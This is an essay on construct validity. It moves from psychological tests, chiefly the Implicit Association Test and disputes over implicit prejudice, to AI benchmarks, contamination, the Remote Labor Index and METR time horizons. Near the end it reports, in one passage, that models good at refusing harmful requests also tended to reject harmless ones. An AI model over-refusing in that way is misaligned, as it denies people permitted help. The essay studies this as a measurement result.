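Cronbach and Meehl call this limit tentative because it rests on the doubtful assumption that the test and the puzzles have nothing in common except creativity. Suppose that persistence also helps people with both, so that U and V correlate at .545. A test with a = .30 and puzzles with d = .50 would then still correlate at .60, though creativity accounted for only 9 per cent of the variance in the test.

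The limits are also uncertain because the correlations are estimates. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation of .40 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .22 to .55, so the upper limit could be anywhere from 69 to 95 per cent. The lower limit could be anywhere from 21 to 51 per cent. Random error in the creativity test lowers the upper limit further. If random error makes up 30 per cent of the variance and arithmetic skill accounts for another 16 per cent, creativity can account for at most 54 per cent.

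### Lumpy and partial constructs

The calculation assumes that "creativity" refers to one thing. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests – the Case of Implicit Social Cognition* (2020) that many psychological constructs don't refer so clearly to one thing, and that this is partly why validity comes in degrees.

Feest calls a construct "lumpy" if it covers two or more distinct phenomena. The name "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A test that detects both is a good test for jade but a poor one for jadeite. She also says that a test can be valid relative to a "partial" construct, meaning that it measures only some of the construct's features.

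Her main example is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the sorting test whose use for ranking individuals Borsboom questioned. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced it in 1998. If a person sorts faces and words faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do, the researcher infers that the person associates white people more strongly with good things than black people.

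Psychologists disagree about what makes such an attitude "implicit". According to Feest, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji hold that people cannot accurately identify these attitudes by introspection. Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen think people are usually somewhat aware of them but that the reactions are automatic. Russell Fazio rejects the division into implicit and explicit attitudes and distinguishes only between ways of retrieving an attitude from memory.

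Jan De Houwer and colleagues argued in 2009 that suggestive correlations are not enough to validate an implicit test. In their view, researchers must also show that the attitude causes the scores, explain how it does so, specify in what sense the process is automatic, and provide evidence that it is. De Houwer and colleagues compared the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with affective priming, in which people judge a word as good or bad just after seeing a face. Experiments that changed people's associations gave better evidence for the IAT as a measure of attitudes than for priming, but researchers understood better how attitudes affect priming scores. The team concluded that it was not entirely clear what most implicit tests measured.

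Brian Nosek and Greenwald replied that these demands tied the test to one narrow theory too early. They required only that a person could take the test without being aware of how the attitude affected her responses. Feest points out that this covers three kinds of people. One does not know that she has the attitude, another knows but does not realize that it affects her answers, and a third knows both but cannot stop it. The IAT does not distinguish between them, so Feest thinks it can at best be valid relative to a "lumpy" construct that groups all three together.

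Suppose that attitudes people are unaware of account for 10 per cent of the variance in IAT scores, and attitudes they know about but cannot control account for another 15 per cent. "Implicit attitudes" in the broad sense, which includes both kinds, then account for 25 per cent. Both the 10 and 25 per cent figures are correct, but a researcher who wants to know about unconscious attitudes should use the 10 per cent figure.

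A danger in Feest's approach is that a psychologist can raise a test's validity just by broadening the construct. IAT scores depend partly on how easily people switch between sorting rules. If "implicit attitude" were loose enough to include that skill, the construct would explain a larger share of the variation in scores even though the test had not improved. Lumpy constructs are therefore easier to defend as a temporary stage. Nosek and colleagues took this view in 2011, when they expected the field to move from lumping to splitting.

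To explain partial measurement, Feest draws on Edouard Machery's view that an attitude is a broad disposition to show certain behaviour, emotions and beliefs. A test might measure quick emotional reactions to a group but not beliefs about it. Its scores could then depend almost entirely on the attitude, but only on a small part of it.

### One kind of prejudice or two?

If a race Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures prejudice, its scores should be related to how people treat others. Feest cites a 2009 meta-analysis of 122 research reports, in which race IATs correlated with relevant behaviour at roughly .20, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variance, and questionnaires at roughly .10, accounting for about 1 per cent. In most of the other areas covered, such as political preferences, questionnaires predicted behaviour better than implicit tests. A 2013 meta-analysis cast doubt on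 even the modest result for race.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 reports on 36,071 people. The correlation between the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and behaviour depended heavily on how the studies were designed. It averaged .37 in studies that, among other things, used a standard IAT and measured behaviour closely related to the attitude, and .02 in studies that lacked such features. Few studies fell into either group, but the gap is a reason not to treat the overall average as a fixed property of the test.

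Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) often correlate weakly with questionnaires about the same attitude. This could mean that the IAT measures a second, hidden kind of prejudice, or that both tests measure the same prejudice badly. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji examined these possibilities in *Implicit attitude measures* (2001). Students took the IAT, two other implicit tests and the Modern Racism Scale questionnaire four times, two weeks apart. The three implicit tests formed a single latent factor, which correlated at .45 with the questionnaire. Psychologists have often cited the study as evidence for two constructs.

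In *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019), Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed the published correlations from 93 students. He let all four tests depend on one prejudice factor and accounted separately for what repetitions of the same test had in common. The standard IAT had an average loading of .47 on this factor, so prejudice accounted for about 22 per cent of the variance in a single IAT. The questionnaire's average loading was .40. Multiplying the two loadings gives an expected correlation of only .19 between one IAT and one questionnaire, even if both measure the same prejudice.

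Schimmack is right that a low correlation does not show there are two kinds of prejudice. His claim that one factor fits better is less well supported. Some versions of his model did fit better, but they allowed many extra correlations between repetitions of the same test. His final, simpler version scores the same as the original model on a standard index of fit (.977). With 93 students, the data are compatible with either view.

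A larger dispute followed over data from Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) compares his model with theirs. The table shows how strongly each political attitude predicted past voting after controlling for the other.

| Attitude | Vianello and Bar-Anan's model | Schimmack's model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | .10 | .71 |
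| Implicit | .66 | .11 |

The two models use the same data, but one attributes nearly all the predictive power to explicit political attitudes and the other to implicit ones. These attitudes correlated at .9 in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, so there was little information to separate their effects. Schimmack reports that his model is simpler and fits better, which favours it, but results this different give little reason for confidence in either set of figures.

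*Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?* (2021), a reply to Schimmack, argues that his findings could be correct without making the test invalid. The IAT might capture automatic processes even if it and the questionnaires reflect the same underlying attitude. This would fit Fazio's theory that people have one attitude and retrieve it in different ways, but it would not support the stronger claim that the IAT reveals a separate attitude people don't know they have.

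### Can an attribute half exist?

Borsboom's causal definition seems to rule out degrees of validity, because an attribute either exists and affects the scores or does not. De Houwer and colleagues agree with him that it makes no sense to call a test a valid measure of something that does not exist. Nosek and colleagues are more pragmatic. They describe definitions of psychological constructs as "arbitrary" and say they should be judged by their usefulness.

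Feest replies that the objection treats two questions as one. Whether a construct refers to something real is a yes-or-no question about the world, while how good a test is relative to a construct is a matter of degree that concerns the test and what we know about it. A construct might combine something real with a few mistakes, or describe only a small part of something real. A test can then be partly valid relative to the construct, as long as something the construct covers causes some of the variance in scores. Feest thinks both sides in the IAT dispute should accept this much realism.

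*A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* treats implicit bias as a pattern of responding shaped by a person's history, not as a hidden mental construct. On this view, an Implicit Association Test (IAT) score is a sample of the behaviour itself. The sample could still be good or bad, but the test would have no hidden attitude to measure.

Feest's reply shows that validity can come in degrees even if existence does not, but it does not refute Borsboom's definition. He already separates whether a test measures an attribute from how precisely it does so, and could say that Feest is describing precision. If the attribute is a single real thing, the two positions are easy to combine. Borsboom asks whether the attribute accounts for any of the variance in test scores, and Feest asks how much it accounts for and how much of the construct the test covers. Feest's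 question is usually more useful, since even a tiny share of the variance satisfies Borsboom's definition.

Borsboom and Feest still disagree about constructs that lump separate attributes together. If "implicit attitude" covers two attributes, Borsboom would have to ask whether the test measures each one, because there is no single attribute for it to measure. Feest allows one judgment about both together. Her approach is convenient while psychologists cannot tell the attributes apart, but his is safer once they can, because a combined judgment could be based entirely on the attribute that nobody was interested in.

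### Why a single coefficient misleads

Schimmack wants psychologists to put a number on validity so that better tests can replace worse ones. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, he reports that a few studies using several methods found 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales to be valid. He doubts that tests with less than 30 per cent valid variance are of much practical use. These figures are more informative than the usual statement that a test "has been validated", but they are easy to misread.

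The IAT's validity varies with what it is used to measure, so no single figure describes it. In *The Implicit Association Test* (2021), Schimmack estimates that the valid share of the variance in scores is about 20 per cent for racial preferences and 64 per cent for political orientation, and that it is low for self-esteem.

The figure also depends on the statistical model. Replication Index, the blog where Schimmack publishes many of his reanalyses, describes two models of data from a 2018 article. The valid share of the race IAT was 43 per cent in a model that ignored what different versions of the IAT share because they use the same method, and 22 per cent in a model that included it. The test therefore passes Schimmack's 30 per cent mark only in the first model. The second model fitted better, so the lower figure is more credible.

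Researchers who agree on a test's valid share must still decide whether the test is good enough for their purpose. If the IAT's valid share is 22 per cent, and attitudes and scores follow a normal distribution, about 30 per cent of people who score one standard deviation above average have an attitude below the average. The test is then far too inaccurate to judge how prejudiced one person is. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* compared six implicit tests on three topics and found that all gave wide confidence intervals for individuals, though the IAT and its variants did better than some of the others.

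The same test could work well for comparing groups. If the attitudes of two groups of 1,000 people differ by half a standard deviation, their average scores should differ by about .47 × .5 = .235 standard deviations. That is about five times the standard error, so the researcher would almost certainly detect the difference. She would have to assume that nothing else, such as familiarity with computers, affected the two groups' scores differently.

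For these reasons, researchers should report a validity coefficient with the construct, the population and the model behind it. They should judge coverage and fitness for use separately. Cronbach and Meehl likewise thought researchers could not reduce all the evidence to a single simple coefficient.

### When a test fails, does its construct fail too?

In 2017 Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock argued that psychologists should retire the construct of implicit prejudice because of the weak predictive results. Feest objects that a construct may be worth pursuing even if its current tests are poor.

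In a one-factor model, a test and a behaviour have only prejudice in common, so their correlation is the test's loading on prejudice multiplied by the correlation between prejudice and the behaviour. A correlation of about .20 could therefore come from a poor test of an attitude that predicts the behaviour fairly well (.47 × .43) or from an excellent test of one that predicts it weakly (.90 × .22).

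Results can also change with the choice of test. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures of Bias and Prejudice* used four implicit tests to predict 250 outcomes on ten topics. No two tests led to the same conclusion in more than 75 per cent of the analyses. The single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group instead of comparing two, improved on predictions from questionnaires alone nearly twice as often as the next best test. A psychologist who used only one of the other tests might have abandoned the construct too soon.

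Feest also appeals to experience, noting that the idea of implicit bias makes sense to many women and members of minorities. She cites an experiment in which science professors offered a lower starting salary to an applicant with a woman's name than to one with a man's name and the same CV. Such results are good evidence of discrimination but weak evidence for implicit attitudes, because the professors might have been aware of their prejudice and unwilling to admit it. Feest grants that everyday experience does not establish that implicit attitudes exist.

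Repeated failure should eventually count against a construct. Cronbach and Meehl write that nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct "in the face of recurrent negative results". The most serious threat to implicit prejudice as a construct is that it may be redundant. If several good implicit tests kept measuring the same attitude as good questionnaires, psychologists could keep the construct of prejudice and use the Implicit Association Test as a rough measure of it, but they would have no reason to believe in a second, unconscious kind.

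## What a benchmark score says about an AI system's capability

AI researchers also infer hidden capacities from scores. A **benchmark** is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A **capability** is what a system can do, as distinct from its score on one occasion. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a widely cited 2021 definition by Raji and colleagues, which describes a benchmark as data plus a metric, "conceptualized as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities". Somebody therefore has to decide that the data represent the ability. Raji and colleagues, and Jacobs and Wallach in the same year, were among the first to complain that computer scientists seldom define their concepts clearly or test whether a benchmark measures them.

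### From "mathematical reasoning" to a percentage

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, as its worked example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, the items are the individual problems, and an answer scores a point if it exactly matches the reference answer. A system's developer then publishes the percentage as evidence that the system can reason, but any step from the definition of the capability to this final claim can fail.

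**The definition of the capability** may be too vague. An engineer asking about "mathematical ability" may want to know how often a system will get sums right in an accounting program, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it solves problems as people do. Wallach and colleagues, whose framework Branford and Kraft describe, advise researchers to settle on one definition before building the test. GSM8K's makers wrote that their problems were hard because they required both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A single percentage can't show which of the two a system lacks, so Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill each problem requires.

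**The task** may also require skills the benchmark isn't meant to measure. A system can set up a word problem correctly and then multiply wrongly. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but a model that reasoned equally well without one would score lower. Bean and colleagues prefer to let every system answer with an expression, such as 12 × 3 + 5 × 8, and have the scoring program calculate the result.

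The items in a benchmark may be a poor sample of the capability it is meant to measure. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on AIME would not predict how well a system handles large numbers. Tests written for people also assume things that are true of people but may not be true of language models.

The scoring rule may reject good answers or accept bad ones. If the reference answer is 76 and a system writes "seventy-six pounds", a strict program marks it wrong. A system whose two errors cancel out gets full marks.

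A claim based on a benchmark score may go beyond what the benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but they want a clearer argument when someone moves from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Kane would call this step an extrapolation. It needs evidence from reasoning tasks that involve no arithmetic, which more word problems cannot supply.

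### Four questions about a higher score

Suppose a developer adds a new training method and its model's score on GSM8K rises from 60 to 66 per cent. A reader could doubt this result for different reasons under each of the four kinds of validity.

| Validity | Question about the rise | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Did the new method cause it? | The new model also had a calculator |
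| External | Would the method also raise scores with new problems, other prompts or other models? | The gain disappears when someone rewords the problems |
| Ecological | Do the problems resemble what users ask, and do the scores predict how well the model answers them? | Users leave out facts or add irrelevant ones |
| Construct | Do the scores reflect mathematical reasoning? | The model has learned to recognize a few types of problem |

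*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark that responds to meaningful changes in a model can be useful even if it is a bad basis for claims about a broad capability. An engineer choosing between two training methods mainly needs internal validity, while a school that wants to use the model as a tutor also needs the other kinds of validity.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well researchers justify benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark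 of capabilities.

One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. A second expert sorted the answers into simpler categories, which the first then checked.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave a contested definition (among papers with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
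| Took all their items from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 47.8 per cent figure excludes papers that give no definition. Including them raises the share with a missing or contested definition to about 59 per cent (21.8 + 0.478 × 78.2).

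The 53.4 per cent figure is generous because it includes papers that offered only a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Probably few of these papers came close to the mix of correlations, group differences and experiments that Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

Ignoring statistics is easier to fix and does obvious harm. If one model answers 70 per cent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 74 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, assuming their successes are independent. The second model's lead could easily be luck, but a league table would still rank it first.

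Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement averaged .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another team might have reached somewhat different percentages. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some of the most influential. Neither problem is likely to explain a figure as low as 16 per cent.

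Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the capability, measure nothing else, choose representative items, state the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for leaks, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity. Error analysis deserves more attention than it gets, because it gives evidence of how a model reaches its answers, as response times and eye movements do for people. If most of a model's wrong answers on GSM8K contain sound reasoning and a slip in multiplication, the score partly measures arithmetic. Outsiders can check this only if they can see the model's answer to each question, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing such data.

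### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats such leaks, along with mistakes by the people who label the answers, as threats to a benchmark's reliability. In psychometrics, both are sources of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that they affect scores for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Reliability there refers to how repeatable scores are, and neither problem is random. A model that has memorized an answer will probably recall it again tomorrow, and an incorrect answer key will mark the same correct answer wrong every time, so scores can be perfectly repeatable despite both problems.

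Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. Model A has memorized the answers to 200 of them and can solve 60 per cent of questions it has never seen, so it scores 200 + 0.60 × 800 = 680. Model B has memorized none but can solve 65 per cent, so it scores 650 and ranks below a weaker model. If both had memorized the same 200 answers, B would win by 720 to 680. Leaked answers therefore distort a ranking most when some models have memorized more of them than others.

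If 50 of the 1,000 answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly scores 950, while one that has memorized the key scores 1,000. These errors hardly affect comparisons between weak models, since a gap of 20 percentage points in ability still shows up as a gap of 19. They matter much more near the top, where a score above 95 per cent is a reason to suspect that the model has memorized some of the key.

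Bean and colleagues report that models score significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and they think the likely reason is contamination, meaning that GSM8K questions leaked into the training data. The drop is an imperfect measure of the leak because the new questions may also be a little harder.

Developers can inflate a model's score without copying test questions by training it on very similar ones. Branford and Kraft describe the suspicion that developers do this for SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. They also criticize the arrangements for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, used it to advertise its o3 model, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't rule out that o3's score was inflated, though this doesn't prove it was.

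### Projects that clients paid for

One response to these problems is to use real work and keep most of it secret. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. The projects include animations, architectural plans, computer games and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The client's brief and files are given to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, and the agent must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

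In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or about six of the benchmark's 240 projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 1 to 5 per cent for the first score and 35 to 48 per cent for the second, so luck in the choice of projects cannot explain the rise.

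The evaluators' 94.4 per cent agreement rate, reported by Mazeika and colleagues, is weaker support for their judgements than it looks, because evaluators would often agree by chance when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree about 95 per cent of the time (.975² + .025²). The researchers' other checks are more convincing. They inspected every piece of work that had passed, and two of them re-examined 50 random projects and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Even an error rate of 5.8 per cent, the highest this result allows, would put the best agent's true score at only about 8 per cent.

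These checks provide little evidence about the accuracy of later scores. Bad work in 2025 often had obvious faults, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved. At a pass rate of 41.3 per cent, evaluators who judged at random would agree only about half the time, so high agreement would now be evidence that they can tell good work from bad.

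The index also leaves out much of remote work. It covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. They acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the missing work. If the kinds of work in the index made up half of the market, an agent that completed 41.3 per cent of them could complete anywhere from 21 to 71 per cent of all projects, depending on how many of the other projects it could do. These omissions are construct underrepresentation if the construct is "the ability to do remote work", but not if it is "the ability to complete self-contained digital projects".

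The construct also determines which failures count. In the 2025 tests, 17.6 per cent of the agents' submissions had problems such as corrupted or unusable files. It is fair to fail a floor plan that won't open if the test measures whether a client could use the work, but the broken file is irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know whether the agent understands architecture.

A system's score also depends on the scoring rule. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the money ($1,720 out of $143,991), because it succeeded mainly on cheaper ones. The score also reflects the model together with its tools. GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent when it worked by typing commands and 0.8 per cent when it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard, though that is a difference of about two projects, too few to show that one method is better.

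Claude Fable 5.2's result is strong evidence that an AI agent can now do a large minority of such projects to a professional standard. Its automation rate of 41.3 per cent does not mean that it has 41.3 per cent of a freelancer's ability, because its work was compared with one professional's finished work, which a client had already accepted. A second freelancer given the same brief might not match that work every time. The automation rate also probably does not measure a single capability, since sound editing, logo design and mechanical drawing require different skills. It is closer to what Borsboom calls an index, like socio-economic status. Two agents could both score 40 per cent and succeed on largely different projects.

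### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an agent's capability in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define the 50 per cent **time horizon** as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that

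p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is its time horizon and b shows how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of two hours and b = 1 would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon is often mistaken for how long an agent can work alone.

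A 50 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks can be read in two ways, like John's .70 probability of answering an arithmetic question correctly. It could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. Asking John the same question repeatedly wouldn't settle the matter, because he would remember it, but METR can start a model afresh, and it runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This result falls between the two readings, so a user with one particular task can't assume that the odds are even.

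Human time is itself only an indicator of difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, but it relies on estimates for some tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much errors in these times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The growth rate was much more robust, since none of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent.

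Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about two and thirty minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

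Estimates also become less precise when the tasks are too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

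These results are good evidence that AI agents can complete increasingly long software tasks of the kind METR uses. It is less clear whether they reflect a general capability for long, independent work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and to have results that a program can check. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model's measured time horizon therefore depends on the choice of tasks, which a single number doesn't show.

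Newer tests of judgement support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the results useful, although the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Agents' performance varies even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks in one area.

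Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. That is a reasonable warning to forecasters, but METR did not measure the horizons in the comparison, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. We would expect such a gap if agents perform much better on clean tasks than on messy ones. The gap is evidence against the claim that METR's horizon applies to all research, but not against the narrower claim that it applies to well-specified software tasks.

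### Is prediction enough?

A company that wants an AI system for a narrow and stable purpose doesn't need to know what a benchmark measures, as long as high scorers do the company's work well. The block-moving test is useful in the same way to an employer who needs to pick out good workers. A design studio, for example, can try three agents on 50 of its own past projects and choose the best one without a theory of design ability.

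A model's benchmark scores can be predicted even when the capabilities behind them are unclear. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 versions of AI models on twelve benchmarks, four of them based on paid or practical work. Those four did not form a distinct factor, but three statistical factors predicted a model's score on each of them slightly better than one general factor did, at least with the methods that predicted best. A buyer could use those predictions without deciding how many capabilities the models have. The same question arises in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of agreement among 56 benchmarks.

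But Zhu predicted scores on other benchmarks, not success at work. In the same data, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Because newer models tend to be better, a buyer could make tolerable predictions from release dates, even though a release date doesn't measure capability. Release dates also wouldn't help the buyer when it matters, for instance when choosing between two models released in the same week.

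Predictions based on benchmark scores can fail in a similar way. Suppose that among thirty older models, those that scored 90 per cent on a programming benchmark also completed 80 per cent of a company's tasks. A developer then trains a new model on problems much like the benchmark's, and it scores 90 per cent but completes only half of the tasks. The correlation among the older models could not have revealed this problem in advance. The score may have predicted success because solving the problems required finding faults in unfamiliar code. Someone who knew this could have checked whether the new model still solved them that way. Cronbach and Meehl's employer faces less of this risk because job applicants don't change fundamentally every few months and few of them have trained on the test.

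Testing whether benchmark scores predict an outcome also requires earlier cases where the outcome is known. A government that wants to know whether an AI system could run a research laboratory without human help has no such cases. It has to work out what running the laboratory would require of the system and whether the benchmark tasks require the same things, and it can't do either without a theory of the capability.

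## What correlations between AI benchmarks show

AI researchers can check benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and each should agree less closely with a benchmark of a different capacity.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability and no two benchmarks correlate, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. In the other, a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. Actual scores are much closer to the second extreme. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, more than is typical of human tests.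 The study treats this as strong evidence for a "general capability" factor. But even in people's scores, a general factor need not have a general cause, and the factor in AI scores could also arise because the models differ enormously in size and release date and many of them are related.

### Do "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks differ?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Benchmarks got the same label if their makers described them in similar terms.

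The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the typical model did almost as well as the best one, and four more on which scores depended too much on the form of the answer. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for the way from an office to a garden. Forty-seven of the 53 models scored zero on every one of those questions.

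The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Summarization benchmarks stood apart from the other capability benchmarks. Among the rest, pairs with the same label correlated no more strongly, on average, than pairs with different labels.

Overall scores don't show which questions a model got right, so the researchers also analysed individual answers on 37 of the benchmarks. They used an **item response model**, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version,

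P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27 per cent if it is one unit lower. Difficulty is the one parameter that varies between questions.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. They measured accuracy as the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much separate abilities improved this accuracy.

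| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | .002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | .011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | .016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | .021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | .062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were clearly different abilities, separate estimates should help most when a pair contains one benchmark of each, but they helped slightly more when both benchmarks tested reasoning. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to reject harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

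These correlations are not enough to conclude that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. "Reasoning" here covers school mathematics, law-school admission questions and filling in missing entries in a table, so the label may be too broad to identify any particular ability. The formula also doesn't correct for guessing, though a model that picks at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. Most importantly, Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, all the correlations will be high, which may obscure a real but smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge.

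### Safety labels and scoring formats

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Many pairs of bias benchmarks, and many pairs of refusal benchmarks, had correlations that were close to zero or negative. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. One bias benchmark rewards models for treating groups differently when the context calls for it, while others penalize differences in treatment, so a model could do well on the first and badly on the others.

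Other results look more like method variance. Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, models' gender scores should correlate strongly across benchmarks, and so should their race scores. But the average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was .72 higher than that between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias.

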